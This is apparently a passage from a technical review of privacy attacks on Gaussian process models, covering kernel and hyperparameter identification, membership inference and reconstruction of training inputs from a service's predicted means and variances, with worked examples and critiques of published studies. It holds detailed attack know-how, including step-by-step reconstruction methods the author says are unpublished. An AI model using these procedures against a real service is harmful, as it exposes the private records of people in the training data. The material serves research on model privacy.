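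These figures conflict with the stated accuracy. Grosse and colleagues put the error for long lengthscales at 0.006 to 0.008 times the true lengthscale, but 17.28 and 2.16 are both off by 0.08 times the true value, ten times the larger figure. The design of the experiment also makes the smaller error implausible. The trial lengthscales include the true value and are spaced 0.02 times that value apart, so an estimate from a single run is either exact or off by at least one step, and an error of 0.08 times the true value is four steps.

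They also call the procedure a binary search, but it is a sweep centred on the true lengthscale, which a real attacker would not know. No estimate from this sweep can be wrong by more than about 50%, and a lengthscale picked at random from the range would be wrong by 25% on average. The 8% error is better than chance, but the experiment doesn't show how well the attack would work over a realistic range. Searching a wider range would take only modest extra computation, since about 50 lengthscales spaced 8% apart cover 0.3 to 16, the smallest and largest values in the study. The greater risk is that a wider search would find a false minimum, especially where the curve is nearly flat.

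Grosse and colleagues suggest that long lengthscales are easier to find because small changes in the data affect them less. A flat function depends on broad patterns that two samples of the same population share, while a wiggly one depends on the individual records. On Drebin, the short lengthscale may also be harder to find because many test inputs are too far from the training data for the model to make an informative prediction. When the classifier with the short lengthscale could reject inputs whose output was zero, its accuracy fell from 94% to 54.4%, which suggests that about 40% of the test inputs were this far away. The target and the attacker's model give the same output on such inputs, whatever lengthscale the attacker tries.

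### Identifying the kernel

Grosse and colleagues first tried to identify the kernel in the same way as the lengthscale. In the preprint, they gave the attacker all the training data, trained GPs with several kernels, and compared their outputs with the target's. The GP with the target's RBF kernel often wasn't the closest. At short lengthscales, the distances for different kernels were often similar, and the comparison identified the kernel correctly only on Bank. At long lengthscales, a polynomial kernel was often closest to the RBF target. They concluded that an attacker could not deduce the kernel by comparing outputs.

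The published version reverses this conclusion with a different test. Different kernels can fit nearly the same function near the data but extrapolate differently, so Grosse and colleagues query away from the data. Their attacker knows that the target is a GP classifier with an RBF, linear or polynomial kernel, and submits one input with every feature set to 0 and another with every feature set to 1. If the output is close to 0.5, the attacker infers an RBF kernel, because an RBF classifier returns to its prior far from the data.

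If neither output is near 0.5, the attacker submits a batch of ordinary test inputs to distinguish the linear kernel from the polynomial one. Grosse and colleagues assumed that a linear kernel would classify less confidently. The attacker averages the outputs above 0.5 and those below 0.5, and concludes that the kernel is polynomial if the averages differ by more than 0.7. Grosse and colleagues set this threshold on a separate credit data set to avoid tuning it on the evaluation data.

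The test succeeded in most cases, and usually 10 inputs in the second step did as well as 500. Its failures follow from its assumptions:

- On three tasks, the linear kernel fitted the data so well that the classifier was confident, and the attacker took it for polynomial. Grosse and colleagues count this as three cases of eight, although they excluded Drebin for the linear and polynomial kernels because accuracy there was close to guessing, which leaves seven.
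- On Spam, the attacker took the polynomial kernel for RBF. An output near 0.5 can also mean that the query lies on the boundary between the classes.
- In some Bank and SVHN cases, the attacker took the RBF kernel for polynomial or linear, because with a long lengthscale the outputs were still far from 0.5 at the two artificial inputs. Inputs with every feature set to 10 or −10 gave the right answer, but a service can easily refuse those.

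The failures on Bank and SVHN weaken the claim by Grosse and colleagues that the attack works at any lengthscale. The lengthscale determines which inputs count as far from the data, and a limited input range may contain none of them. If a model has four features that each run from 0 to 1, no two inputs are more than 2 apart. With a lengthscale of 2 and a signal variance of 1, the kernel value between them is at least 0.607, so the model's predictions never return to the prior in that range.

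The all-zeros query also can't distinguish a linear kernel with no constant term from an RBF kernel when the training data are far from the all-zeros point, so only the all-ones query can separate the two. This follows from the standard equations. The linear kernel is the dot product of the two inputs, so its value is 0 whenever one input is all zeros. With a zero prior mean, the classifier then returns 0.5, as an RBF classifier does far from its training data.

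A regression service that returns variances would make the test easier. Under an RBF kernel, the variance levels off at the signal variance as the query moves away from the data, while under a linear kernel it grows with the square of the distance from the origin. Two distant queries, one twice as far out as the other, would therefore distinguish the two kernels without a threshold. No published attack on a GP has used this comparison.

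All of these tests choose from a list of candidates. Grosse and colleagues note that theirs would fail on a custom kernel, and Wang and Gong warn that recovering the algorithm and its hyperparameters together may sometimes be impossible, because two different algorithms can produce exactly the same weights.

### Later work on stealing hyperparameters

Later research has mostly studied other models and other kinds of hyperparameter. The survey *Inference Attacks* (2024) notes that attacks like Wang and Gong's apply only to simple algorithms such as ridge regression, support vector machines and small neural networks. A GP with an RBF kernel is simple in this sense because its weights solve an explicit equation. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) still describes hyperparameter recovery as solving gradient equations for the regularisation constant, as Wang and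 Gong did in 2018.

*AIRAVATA* (Duddu and Rao, 2019) models how much an attacker learns about a neural network's hyperparameters, such as the number and type of layers, by combining several attacks. Some use only queries and response times, while others measure the hardware's power consumption or memory access. Even an attacker who combines them is unlikely to recover a network with certainty, partly because its training is random. Exact GP training is not random once the hyperparameters are fixed, which is why the output comparison by Grosse and colleagues works so well when the attacker has the same data.

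*(A)iSpy* (2026) describes a different attack, in which tampered training software hides the hyperparameters in the model so that the attacker can later read them from its weights or through queries. Its experiments, which include language models, also show how much the choice of hyperparameters matters. Fine-tuning the small model DistilGPT-2 with randomly chosen hyperparameters raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error on text, from 102.1 before fine-tuning to 175.0 afterward.

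Grosse has since worked on attacks that don't need the hyperparameters. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Grosse, 2025) examines attacks that train a substitute model on an image classifier's outputs, and describes these as the largest group of model stealing attacks.

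## Testing whether a known record was in the training data

Once an attacker has the kernel and the hyperparameters, only the training records are missing. An attacker who holds candidate records can test them one at a time by looking for the effect that a training record has on the model's predictions at and around its own input.

### The variance at a training input

A training record lowers the posterior variance at its own input. If a GP for regression has only one training record, the variance formula gives, at that record's input,

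s² − s⁴/(s² + σ²) = s²σ²/(s² + σ²)

where s² is the signal variance and σ² the noise variance. Further records can only lower the variance, so no training input can have a variance above this limit, wherever the other records lie. An attacker who knows s² and σ² can therefore exclude any candidate whose variance exceeds the limit. The limit follows from a lemma in *Differential Privacy of Gaussian Process Posterior Sampling*, but its use as a membership test is not a published attack. If the service includes the noise in the variances it reports, the attacker adds σ² to the limit too.

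In the running example, the limit is 0.1/1.1 = 0.0909. The variance is 0.0869 at the training inputs 0 and 1, so both pass. The input 0.5 also passes, with a variance of 0.0873, although it was not in the training data. At 0.25 the variance is 0.0825, lower than at either training input. Every input from about −0.04 to 1.04 passes. Failing the test proves that a candidate was absent, but a candidate that passes may also have been absent, because neighbouring records can lower the variance just as much.

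With a lengthscale of 0.2, the same test works almost perfectly. The variance is 0.0909 at the two training inputs and 0.9965 at 0.5. Even a candidate 0.01 away from a training input has a variance of 0.0932 and fails the test. Each record lowers the variance only in its immediate surroundings, so records further away can't give a candidate a low variance.

For classifiers the limit is much less useful, because the noise variance is replaced by 1/(π(1 − π)), where π is the fitted probability. This quantity is at least 4 and has no maximum. With a signal variance of 1, the variance at a training input can be as high as 0.8 if the fitted probability is 0.5, and as high as 0.99, almost the prior variance, if the fitted probability is 0.99. In the earlier classification example, the variance is 0.754 at the training inputs 0 and 1 but 0.724 at 0.5, which is not a training input, so an attacker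 who looked for the lowest variance would choose the non-member.

### Using the candidate's label

A candidate record usually comes with a label, and training on the record pulls the predicted mean towards that label. The likelihood ratio attack, a standard membership attack on neural networks, combines this effect with the change in variance. The attacker trains reference models with and without the candidate and checks which group the target resembles. Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, show that for GP regression the score has an exact formula:

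score = ½ ln(v₀/v₁) + (y − m₀)²/2v₀ − (y − m₁)²/2v₁

Here y is the candidate's label, m₀ and v₀ are the mean and variance predicted at its input by a model trained without the candidate, and m₁ and v₁ are those predicted by a model trained with it. Both variances include the noise. An attacker can use a service's answers as m₁ and v₁ and compute m₀ and v₀ from a model trained without the candidate. If the candidate was not in the service's training data and the attacker's model is otherwise the same as the service's, the two predictions agree and the score is 0.

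In the running example, the record at input 1 has label 0.113. The model predicts a mean of 0.878 and a variance of 0.766 there without the record, and a mean of 0.213 and a variance of 0.187 with it. The score is 0.705 + 0.383 − 0.027 = 1.06, so the label is about 2.9 times as likely under the model that includes the record.

The first term depends on how isolated the record is. Suppose the owner adds a third record at 0.5. With a lengthscale of 1, the neighbouring records already largely determine the prediction there, and the first term is only 0.12. With a lengthscale of 0.2, it is 0.87. Dodd and colleagues describe these as two ends of a continuum. When a record has close neighbours, adding it hardly changes the variance, so only the shift in the mean can reveal membership. The variance falls sharply when the record is isolated, which is where the attack gains most of its advantage over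 simpler attacks that use only the prediction error.

Dodd and colleagues use GP regression mainly as a tractable model of neural networks, but they also ran the attack on a toy GP. They took few training points from the regions where the function was hard to fit, and varied the share of non-members from those regions. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the attack identified more of the members.

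### Experiments on GP classifiers

Grosse and colleagues tested membership inference on GP classifiers with a short and a long lengthscale for each task, as in their lengthscale experiments. The attacker submits records whose membership they already know, collects the classifier's outputs, and trains a second model to predict membership from those outputs alone. Grosse and colleagues tried neural networks, decision trees, AdaBoost and random forests as the second model, and chose random forests because they consistently performed best. The preprint's explanation is that a random forest can easily split the range of a single output into many small intervals. Grosse and colleagues held back 50 randomly chosen records to measure the attack's accuracy.

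The random forests received the predictive mean, the predictive variance, both together, or the latent mean. When the lengthscale was long and the attacker saw only the predictive mean, the attack failed on everything except the two malware data sets. Attackers did better with the mean and variance together, or with the latent mean:

| Tasks | Short lengthscale | Long lengthscale |
|---|---|---|
| House-number digits (SVHN) | Succeeds | Succeeds |
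| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Succeeds | Fails |
| Malware (Hidost and Drebin) | Fails | Succeeds |
| Spam and banknotes | Fails | Fails |

The latent mean can reveal more than the predictive mean, partly because the link function compresses large values. With a logistic link and no latent variance, latent values of 5 and 6 become probabilities of 0.993 and 0.998, which a service that rounds to two decimals reports as 0.99 and 1.00.

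In the preprint, Grosse and colleagues also gave the random forests the records' features, along with the mean or the variance. The attack then succeeded in every SVHN setting, but its accuracy fell slightly on the malware and MNIST tasks, where the extra features may have led the forest to rely less on the outputs.

Grosse and colleagues expected short lengthscales to make membership easier to infer, because each record then has only a local influence. The MNIST results fit this. To explain the rest of the pattern, they looked at overfitting, differences between the training and test data, and features that are mostly zero.

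Grosse and colleagues measured overfitting as the gap between training and test accuracy. On the banknote data both accuracies were 100%, and the attack failed. On every other data set the gap was larger at the short lengthscale. They conclude that slight overfitting enables the attack, but this explains only the results on the image tasks. On Spam the attack never worked, despite the larger gap at the short lengthscale. On the malware data it succeeded at the long lengthscale, where the gap was smaller.

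To check for distribution drift, meaning differences between the training and test data, Grosse and colleagues measured distances between records as the GP computes them. On all the SVHN tasks, and on one MNIST task at the short lengthscale, these distances varied about 100 times more between the training and test data than within either set. They conclude that the attack worked because the two sets looked different to the classifier. If so, the random forest may have learned to tell two samples apart instead of detecting the effect of training. It would then also flag new records that resemble the training sample. Ruling this out would require drawing the members and non-members at random from a single pool.

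That left the malware data, whose features are mostly zero. On average, fewer than 0.001% of the features are above zero in Drebin and about 12% in Hidost, compared with more than 20% in Spam and well over 70% in the banknote and SVHN data. The MNIST tasks weaken sparsity as an explanation, because 14% to 18% of their features are above zero, close to the figure for Hidost, but the attack on them worked at the short lengthscale and not at the long one.

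The Drebin result is also hard to reconcile with the classifier's outputs at the short lengthscale, where about 40% of the test inputs had a latent output of zero. A training record almost never has a latent output of zero, because its own weight is not zero and its kernel value with itself is the largest possible. An attacker should therefore be able to rule out those test inputs as training records, yet the attack did worse at the short lengthscale than at the long one.

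Grosse and colleagues repeated the attack on the malware data with a sparse GP classifier to test the role of sparse features. The attack's accuracy fell close to chance at the long lengthscale. At the short lengthscale, the attack still worked on Hidost, and on Drebin it did barely better than chance when the attacker had both the mean and the variance. But "sparse" in "sparse GP" refers to the model's few inducing points, not to data that are mostly zeros, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether the zeros caused the leak.

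The attack is also generic, because the random forest uses the output for one query per candidate and doesn't use the formulas for a GP's predictions. An attacker who knew the kernel could also query inputs near the candidate and look for the bump that a training record leaves in the latent mean. A stronger attack might therefore still succeed on Spam and the banknote data, where this one failed.

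### What 50 test records can show

If an attack's true accuracy is p, its accuracy measured on n records has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For an attacker who guesses on a balanced set of 50 records, this is 0.07, so results between about 36% and 64% are consistent with guessing. Reducing the standard error to one percentage point would take 2,500 records.

The membership inference results for standard GPs consist of 80 accuracies, one for each combination of ten tasks, two lengthscales and four sets of outputs. An attacker who guesses gets at least 32 of 50 records right about 3% of the time, so guessing throughout would produce two or three accuracies of 64% or more. Luck is unlikely to explain the SVHN results, where the attack succeeded on every task at both lengthscales. The failures are less certain, because an attack with a true accuracy of 60% would score below 64% in about two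 out of three tests of this size and would look much like guessing.

Average accuracy can also hide the records most at risk, because an attack may do no better than guessing on most records and still identify a few unusual ones with near certainty. Dodd and colleagues therefore measure risk as the share of members that an attack identifies when it wrongly flags only one non-member in 1,000. An experiment with 50 test records, half of them non-members, is too small to measure this, since a single false alarm gives a rate of 4%. This limitation matters a great deal for a GP, because an isolated record changes the variance around it far more than a record with many neighbours does.

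### An attacker who knows all the other records

The strongest attacker knows the whole training set apart from the record in question. Ye, Borovykh and colleagues (2023), in *Leave-One-Out Distinguishability in Machine Learning*, measure how much a single record can reveal to such an attacker. They define leave-one-out distinguishability as the statistical distance between a model's predictions with and without the record. They mostly use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average log-likelihood ratio between the two distributions. It is zero if they are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. For a GP and a single query, it is

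½ [v₀/v₁ − 1 − ln(v₀/v₁) + (m₀ − m₁)²/v₁]

with the same symbols as in the score above, except that the variances no longer include the noise.

In the running example, the table gives the divergence for the record at input 1, calculated from this formula:

| Query | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.47 |
| 0.95 | 4.78 |
| 1 | 4.86 |
| 1.05 | 4.78 |
| 1.5 | 1.59 |

The most revealing query is the record's own input. Ye and colleagues prove part of this in general, showing that the divergence has a stationary point (zero gradient) at the record if the kernel meets two conditions. The first is that the kernel value between any training input and itself is 1, and the second is that the kernel's derivative is zero where its two inputs coincide. An RBF kernel with a signal variance of 1 meets both. The exponential kernel exp(−|x − x′|/ℓ) fails the second because it has a sharp peak where the inputs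 coincide, and the linear kernel generally fails both.

A stationary point can be a maximum, a minimum or neither, so the theorem does not prove that the record is the best query, but experiments by Ye and colleagues support that claim. They moved the query in small steps away from 70 randomly chosen images, and the divergence was always largest at the image itself. They also optimised sets of up to eight queries and never found a set that revealed more than the single query at the record.

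For exact GP regression, these results follow from Bayes' rule, though this argument is not in the study. Adding a record multiplies the probability of each possible function by the likelihood of the record's label, which depends only on the function's value at the record's input. All the evidence about whether the record was present is therefore in that value, and no other set of queries can reveal more. This holds for any kernel, as long as the hyperparameters stay the same. The argument can fail if the owner rescales the features using the training data, because adding a record then changes every input slightly. Ye and colleagues found cases of this kind in which another query revealed slightly more than querying the record itself.

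If the service returns only the mean, the best query may not be at the record itself. In the running example, removing the record at 1 changes the mean by 0.665 there but by 0.719 at 1.32. The variance alone doesn't help find that point, so the attacker has to compute the mean with and without the record and compare the two. Ye and colleagues show that the gradient of the mean's change is close to zero at the record when the record is far from the rest of the data, or when the other records already predict its label. In intermediate cases, the mean can change most at an input near the record.

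Ye and colleagues also used the divergence to recover records that the attacker does not have. They started from random pixels and adjusted the query step by step to increase the divergence. They tested this on the car and plane images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, using a GP whose kernel corresponds to a ten-layer neural network with infinitely wide layers. In 500 runs with randomly chosen missing images, the optimised query generally looked like the missing image and had a similar divergence. In some runs the search stopped at a query with a much lower divergence, but that query still had the shape of the missing image.

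Ye and colleagues judged the resemblance by eye and by comparing the model's predictions for the two images. They also tried three standard image-similarity measures, including the difference per pixel, but report that these did not reflect the visual resemblance. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker can recover a recognisable image, not its exact pixel values.

This attacker needs to compare the predictions with and without the record. A GP service that returns the mean and variance supplies the predictions with the record, and the attacker computes the predictions without it from the other records, the kernel and the hyperparameters. A single query is then enough to decide membership. In the running example, an attacker who has the record at 0 expects a variance at input 1 of 0.666 if the other record is absent and 0.087 if it is present. The variance the service returns will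 match one of these values, which shows whether the other record was in the training data.

The divergence is more informative when the attacker sees only a random draw from the predictions. Ye and colleagues had this case in mind because they use GPs to model the randomness of neural network training, where each trained network is like one draw. In their tests, membership attacks also detected records with a higher divergence more easily.

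Few real attackers know every training record but one. Ye and colleagues relaxed this assumption slightly by hiding three images at once from an attacker who still knew the rest of the training set. They tested ten such groups, with ten searches for each, and about 80% of the searches converged. The image with the highest divergence in its group was recovered 61% of the time, and the image with the lowest only 8% of the time.

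### An attacker who knows only the population

*Training data membership inference via Gaussian process meta-modeling* (2025) presents GP-MIA, which uses a GP to attack neural networks and a boosted-tree model, rather than attacking a GP.

*Differential Privacy of Gaussian Process Posterior Sampling*, the 2026 study of services that release functions sampled from the posterior, describes an attack on a GP itself. The attacker knows the hyperparameters and can generate new data from the same population as the training set, but doesn't know any of the other training records. They simulate many training sets with and without the candidate, and work out how the released functions would behave at the candidate's input in each case. They then apply a likelihood ratio test to the functions the service actually released.

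The target had an exponential kernel with lengthscale 1 and ten training records with inputs between 0 and 1. The labels were −1 for inputs below 0.5 and 1 for inputs from 0.5 upwards, and the candidate was the record at 0.5 with label 1. This set-up favours the attacker because the labels have no noise and a record at the jump strongly affects the predictions around it. It was chosen as a stress test for the study's privacy guarantees.

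The attack's success depended mainly on the ratio of the noise variance to the signal variance. As this ratio rose, the attack became no better than guessing. The variance limit for regression helps explain why. With a signal variance of 1, the limit is 0.09 when the noise variance is 0.1, but 0.91 when the noise variance is 10. In a very noisy model, a single record barely reduces the uncertainty at its own input, so its presence is hard to detect.

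Raising the signal and noise variances together, with their ratio fixed, was less effective. This makes the released functions vary more around the same mean, which hides the effect of the candidate's label. But the candidate's input still changes the shape of the posterior covariance, and this change remains detectable no matter how large the two variances are.

The attack also works better when the attacker sees more functions. When the signal and noise variances were both 4, a single function gave the attacker almost no advantage over guessing. Averaging over more functions improved the estimates of the posterior mean and variance, and the attack's success approached the level it would reach if the service released the exact mean and variance.

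## Recovering training inputs the attacker has never seen

Membership inference can only test records the attacker already holds. An attacker without candidates has to compute the training inputs from the service's answers. In two versions of their study, Grosse and colleagues took opposite positions on whether this is possible.

### The two versions

In the preprint, Grosse and colleagues claimed that an attacker who knows the lengthscales can insert them into the formula for the posterior mean, observe the outputs, and solve a linear system for the training data. With n training records and d features, this would take n + 1 queries if the model has a single lengthscale, and nd + 1 if it has one per feature. If the lengthscales are also unknown, the system is nonlinear, and Grosse and colleagues put the number of queries above nd + 1 or 2nd + 1.

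Grosse and colleagues ruled this out in the version of their paper they presented at a conference in January 2021. They argued that the features are "lost" in the kernel's Hilbert space, an abstract space in which the kernel acts as a dot product, so the attacker has no equations for the individual features. A later revision of their preprint contains the same argument.

The first claim is wrong as stated. The posterior mean is

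m(x) = α₁k(x, x₁) + … + αₙk(x, xₙ)

which is linear in the weights but not in the training inputs, because each input sits inside an exponential. Doubling a weight doubles the height of that record's curve, while doubling an input moves the curve somewhere else. The query counts don't work either. The training inputs have nd unknown coordinates, however many lengthscales the model has. For 500 images of 784 pixels, that makes 392,000 unknowns, and 501 answers can't determine them.

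The second claim is too strong. Each answer still gives the attacker an equation that contains every feature of every training input. These equations are nonlinear, but they usually have a unique solution.

### Why the mean determines the inputs

Barzilai, Margalit and colleagues (2025), in *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data*, proved this for any model whose output is a weighted sum of kernel values, which includes the posterior mean of a GP. Their result requires a strictly positive definite kernel, such as the RBF kernel, so that the matrix of kernel values among any set of distinct inputs is invertible.

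The running example, whose mean is 2k(x, 0) − k(x, 1), illustrates the proof. Suppose a different model, with training inputs 0 and 1.2, had the same mean everywhere. Subtracting one mean from the other would give a weighted sum of three kernel curves, centred on 0, 1 and 1.2, that is zero at every input. Evaluating this sum at 0, 1 and 1.2 would give three linear equations for the three weights. The table of kernel values at these inputs is invertible, so all three weights would have to be zero. But only the first model has a curve at 1, and its weight is −1, so the second model can't exist.

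The exact mean determines every distinct training input with a nonzero weight, along with the weight itself. It doesn't reveal records with a weight of zero or how often the owner measured the same input. The result fails for kernels that aren't strictly positive definite. Under a linear kernel with d features, the mean is determined by d slopes no matter how many records the owner used, and many different data sets give the same slopes.

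Nobody can query every possible input, so Barzilai and colleagues also asked how many queries are enough. Each record has d coordinates and one weight, which makes n(d + 1) unknowns. They proved that for a kernel as smooth as the RBF, more than n(d + 1) random queries are enough with probability 1. That means five queries in the running example, and about 979,000 for a GP trained on all 44,484 cases of the robot arm data, with 21 features each. For kernels with a sharp peak, such as the exponential kernel (which they call the Laplace kernel), the bound is n(d + 2).

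The attacker needs only an upper limit on the number of training records. Surplus candidates end up with a weight of zero or as duplicates of real records. But the theorem assumes that the service's answers are exact and that the attacker has found a set of candidates that reproduces all of them. It doesn't guarantee that a search will find such a set, and Barzilai and colleagues leave that question to future work.

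### One feature: Prony's method

With a single feature and a known lengthscale, no search is necessary. Expanding the square in the RBF kernel shows that multiplying the mean by exp(x²/2ℓ²) turns each Gaussian curve into an exponential:

m(x) exp(x²/2ℓ²) = c₁ exp(x₁x/ℓ²) + … + cₙ exp(xₙx/ℓ²)

where each constant cᵢ depends on that record's weight and input but not on x. Prony's method is a classical technique for recovering the exponents in such a sum. Keller and Plonka (2020), in *Modifications of Prony's Method*, apply it to sums of shifted Gaussians of known width and show that 2n evenly spaced samples are enough to recover n of them.

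In the running example, n is 2, so the attacker needs four queries:

| Query x | Posterior mean | Mean × exp(x²/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3935 | 1.3935 |
| 1 | 0.2131 | 0.3513 |
| 2 | −0.3359 | −2.4817 |
| 3 | −0.1131 | −10.1825 |

Moving one step to the right multiplies each exponential by a fixed factor. A sum of two such sequences always follows a rule in which each term is a fixed combination of the two before it. The attacker finds the rule by solving two linear equations, one for the third term and one for the fourth. In this case, each term is 3.718 times the previous one minus 2.718 times the one before that. The factors are then the roots of

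z² − 3.718z + 2.718 = 0

which are 1 and 2.718, or e. For queries one unit apart and a lengthscale of 1, the training inputs are the natural logarithms of the roots, so they are 0 and 1. The weights follow from linear equations, and an attacker who knows the noise variance can then compute the labels.

An attacker who doesn't know the lengthscale can test a guess with extra queries. If they guess 0.9, the same four answers give inputs of −0.20 and 1.47. The resulting model predicts a mean of 1.035 at −1, but the service returns 1.078, so the guess is wrong. If they guess 2, the polynomial has no real roots. These calculations follow from the standard equations, and no published attack on a GP uses them.

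The method is sensitive to rounding. If the service rounds its four answers to two decimals, the recovered inputs are 0.08 and 0.91, with weights of 2.23 and −1.26 instead of 2 and −1. Most of the error comes from the query at 3, where the attacker multiplies the answer, and its rounding error, by about 90. Queries at −1, 0, 1 and 2 avoid this large factor, and with the same rounding they give inputs of −0.01 and 1.02. An attacker should therefore query close to the data, whereas the best queries for finding the signal variance are far from it.

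Taking more samples than the minimum also helps. Keller and Plonka describe a version of the method that does this and needs only an upper limit on the number of terms. On a sum of five exponentials, the basic method recovered one exponent with an error of about 0.008, and the improved version, with 30 samples, reduced that error to about 0.000002. They also show how to simplify the problem when some exponents are already known, which would help an attacker who has some of the training records.

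These results look better than an attacker on a GP can expect. Keller and Plonka recovered ten shifted Gaussians from 20 samples with errors below one billionth, but they gave the curves an imaginary width parameter. Such curves oscillate instead of decaying, which makes them much easier to separate. A GP's kernel curves become real exponentials, which look more alike. In another of Keller and Plonka's examples, with ten real exponential terms of a different form, the method couldn't recover the exponents precisely, yet the recovered function was still very close to the original. An attacker who got the same result on a GP would copy the predictions well but get the training records wrong.

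Prony's method is harder to use when there are several features. *The Generalized Operator Based Prony Method* (2019) credits Mourrain with an extension to several variables, but the published attacks on kernel models use numerical search to find the inputs instead.

### Attacks on kernel models

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) carried out the first of these attacks on kernel logistic regression in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. This model computes a weighted sum of kernel values for each class, adds a constant, and converts the results into class probabilities. It stores some or all of the training inputs, which Tramèr and colleagues call representers. They trained it with an RBF kernel on 64-pixel images of handwritten digits from ten classes.

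The first model stored 20 randomly chosen digits. The attacker knew this number and had to find 1,490 unknowns:

- 20 × 64 = 1,280 pixel values
- 20 × 10 = 200 weights, one for each stored digit and class
- 10 constants, one per class

Each query returns ten class probabilities, which give ten equations. Tramèr and colleagues made 5,000 queries, for 50,000 equations. They started from random images and adjusted all the unknowns by gradient descent until the copy's probabilities matched the target's. They show five of the stored digits next to the closest extracted images, and the resemblance is clear. They don't report how many of the 20 digits the attack recovered or how large the errors were.

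The second model stored all 1,257 training images, so extracting it would have meant solving for 93,028 unknowns. Tramèr and colleagues instead fitted a copy with ten stored images, which reduced the unknowns to 750, and used 10,000 equations. The extracted images looked like the average training image of each class. These averages show what a typical 3 looks like, which is not very sensitive, and they don't identify anyone's record. They might be more sensitive if each class contained images of one person's face.

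The attack on kernel logistic regression would need changes to work on a GP classifier, a closely related model, because a GP classifier's probabilities also depend on the latent variance. An attacker would have to include this variance in the equations or obtain the latent mean, and nobody has published an experiment that does either.

The attack by Barzilai and colleagues is closer to GP regression, because its main target, kernel ridge regression, makes the same predictions as a GP's posterior mean. They mostly set the regularisation constant to zero, which corresponds to a GP without noise, and report that other values made little difference. The attacker knows the kernel and its width but otherwise sees only the model's outputs. Barzilai and colleagues describe their attack as the first to reconstruct training data from kernels with infinitely many features, although Tramèr and colleagues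 had already extracted digits from a model with an RBF kernel, which is one such kernel.

The attack starts with random images and weights and adjusts both to reduce the squared difference between the copy's outputs and the target's. The queries don't need labels, so an attacker can use any large collection of similar images. For a model trained on 500 photos from CIFAR-10, Barzilai and colleagues used 500,000 queries, including artificially generated photos. The attack took about 11 hours on one GPU.

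They counted a training image as reconstructed if it and one of the candidates were each other's closest match. This says little about quality, so they also reported how many of these pairs had a structural dissimilarity below 0.3. On this scale, identical images score 0, and earlier work had treated scores below 0.3 as high quality. The table shows the share of the 500 training images that met both conditions, for the CIFAR-10 photos and for celebrity faces of 64 × 64 pixels:

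| Target model | CIFAR-10 | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel regression, Laplace kernel | 77% | 57% |
| Kernel regression, RBF kernel | 62.2% | 40.4% |
| Support vector machine, Laplace kernel | not in the comparison | 1.8% |
| Support vector machine, RBF kernel | not in the comparison | 3.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the share was 24.2% for a cubic polynomial kernel and 4.6% for a kernel that describes the training of very wide neural networks. On the faces, kernel regression was much more vulnerable than support vector machines, although Barzilai and colleagues say that there is no clear difference between attacking the two. This is a concern for GPs because GP regression matches kernel regression.

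Using more candidates than training images improved the attack. With 700 candidates for the 500 CIFAR-10 images, the share for the Laplace kernel rose from 77% to 96.6%. Presumably, extra candidates make it more likely that each training image has a candidate near enough to move towards it.

These models returned more information per query than most GPs do. The CIFAR-10 model had ten outputs, one per class, all computed from the same training images. Each query therefore gave the attacker ten equations, for a total of 5 million equations in about 1.54 million unknowns. The face model had 40 outputs, one for each attribute such as hair colour, and 162,770 queries gave 6.5 million equations in 6.2 million unknowns. A GP for regression usually predicts one quantity. If the CIFAR-10 model had only one output, the attacker would need about 1.54 million queries to have as many equations as unknowns.

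An attacker can reduce the number of unknowns by using prior knowledge of what the inputs look like. Barzilai and colleagues tried this with an autoencoder, a neural network that converts a short list of numbers into a realistic image, so that the attacker searches for the short list instead of the pixels. On larger versions of the faces, 128 pixels wide, the share was 78.6% for the Laplace kernel. The autoencoder produces realistic faces even when they are the wrong ones, so a realistic face doesn't show that the attack worked. The researchers checked for this by comparing the results with the true training images, which a real attacker couldn't do.

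In a smaller experiment, Barzilai and colleagues also recovered the kernel's width. The target estimated a probability density from ten points in two dimensions by placing a Gaussian curve on each. The attack fitted the points, their weights and the width together, and the recovered points matched the true ones. Of the published experiments, this one is the closest to recovering a GP's inputs and lengthscales together.

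### Using the variance

All of these attacks use the equivalent of the posterior mean. A GP that also returns its variance gives the attacker other ways to find the inputs. The calculations for GPs in this subsection follow from the standard equations and are not published attacks.

The simplest case is a GP without noise, which owners may choose when the labels come from a deterministic computer simulation. The posterior variance is exactly zero at every training input and positive everywhere else, so the attacker only has to look for zeros. Near a training input, the variance rises with the square of the distance, which limits how precisely the attacker can locate the input. In the running example without noise, a service that rounds to three decimals reports a variance of 0.000 anywhere within about 0.035 of a training input.

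If there is noise, the variance is never zero, and its lowest points may lie between the training inputs. But with one feature and an RBF kernel, the attacker can still use Prony's method. The reduction in variance at x contains the products of pairs of kernel values. The product of two Gaussian curves is another Gaussian curve, centred halfway between them and narrower by a factor of √2. The reduction in variance is therefore a sum of Gaussian curves centred on the training inputs and on the midpoint of each pair. In the running example, it is

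1.306 exp(−x²) + 1.306 exp(−(x − 1)²) − 1.122 exp(−(x − 0.5)²)

Variances at six evenly spaced points are enough to find the centres 0, 0.5 and 1. The outermost centres are always training inputs, and the attacker can recognise 0.5 as their midpoint. The method also reveals records with a weight of zero, which do not show up in the mean. But the number of curves grows roughly with the square of the number of records, so the method soon becomes impractical.

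Joint covariances are far more useful. Suppose the attacker submits a batch of queries Q and subtracts the posterior covariance matrix from the prior one, which they can compute from the kernel. The difference is

D = k(Q, X)(K + σ²I)⁻¹k(X, Q)

When a batch has more queries than there are distinct training inputs, the rank of D (its number of linearly independent rows) almost always equals the number of distinct training inputs. The attacker therefore learns this number before finding any of the inputs.

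D also provides a test for each input. If the batch is large enough, some combinations of the queries give zero when multiplied by D. The same combinations must also give zero when applied to the kernel values between the queries and any training input. In the running example, the attacker can use queries at −1, 0.5 and 2. D has rank 2, so there are two training inputs, and the combination that gives zero has weights of 1, −0.841 and 1. The attacker then calculates

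k(−1, z) − 0.841k(0.5, z) + k(2, z)

for different trial inputs z. The result is −0.191 at 0.5 and 0.738 at 2, and it is zero only at 0 and 1, the two training inputs. If the service rounds its covariances to two decimals, the zeros move only to −0.01 and 1.01.

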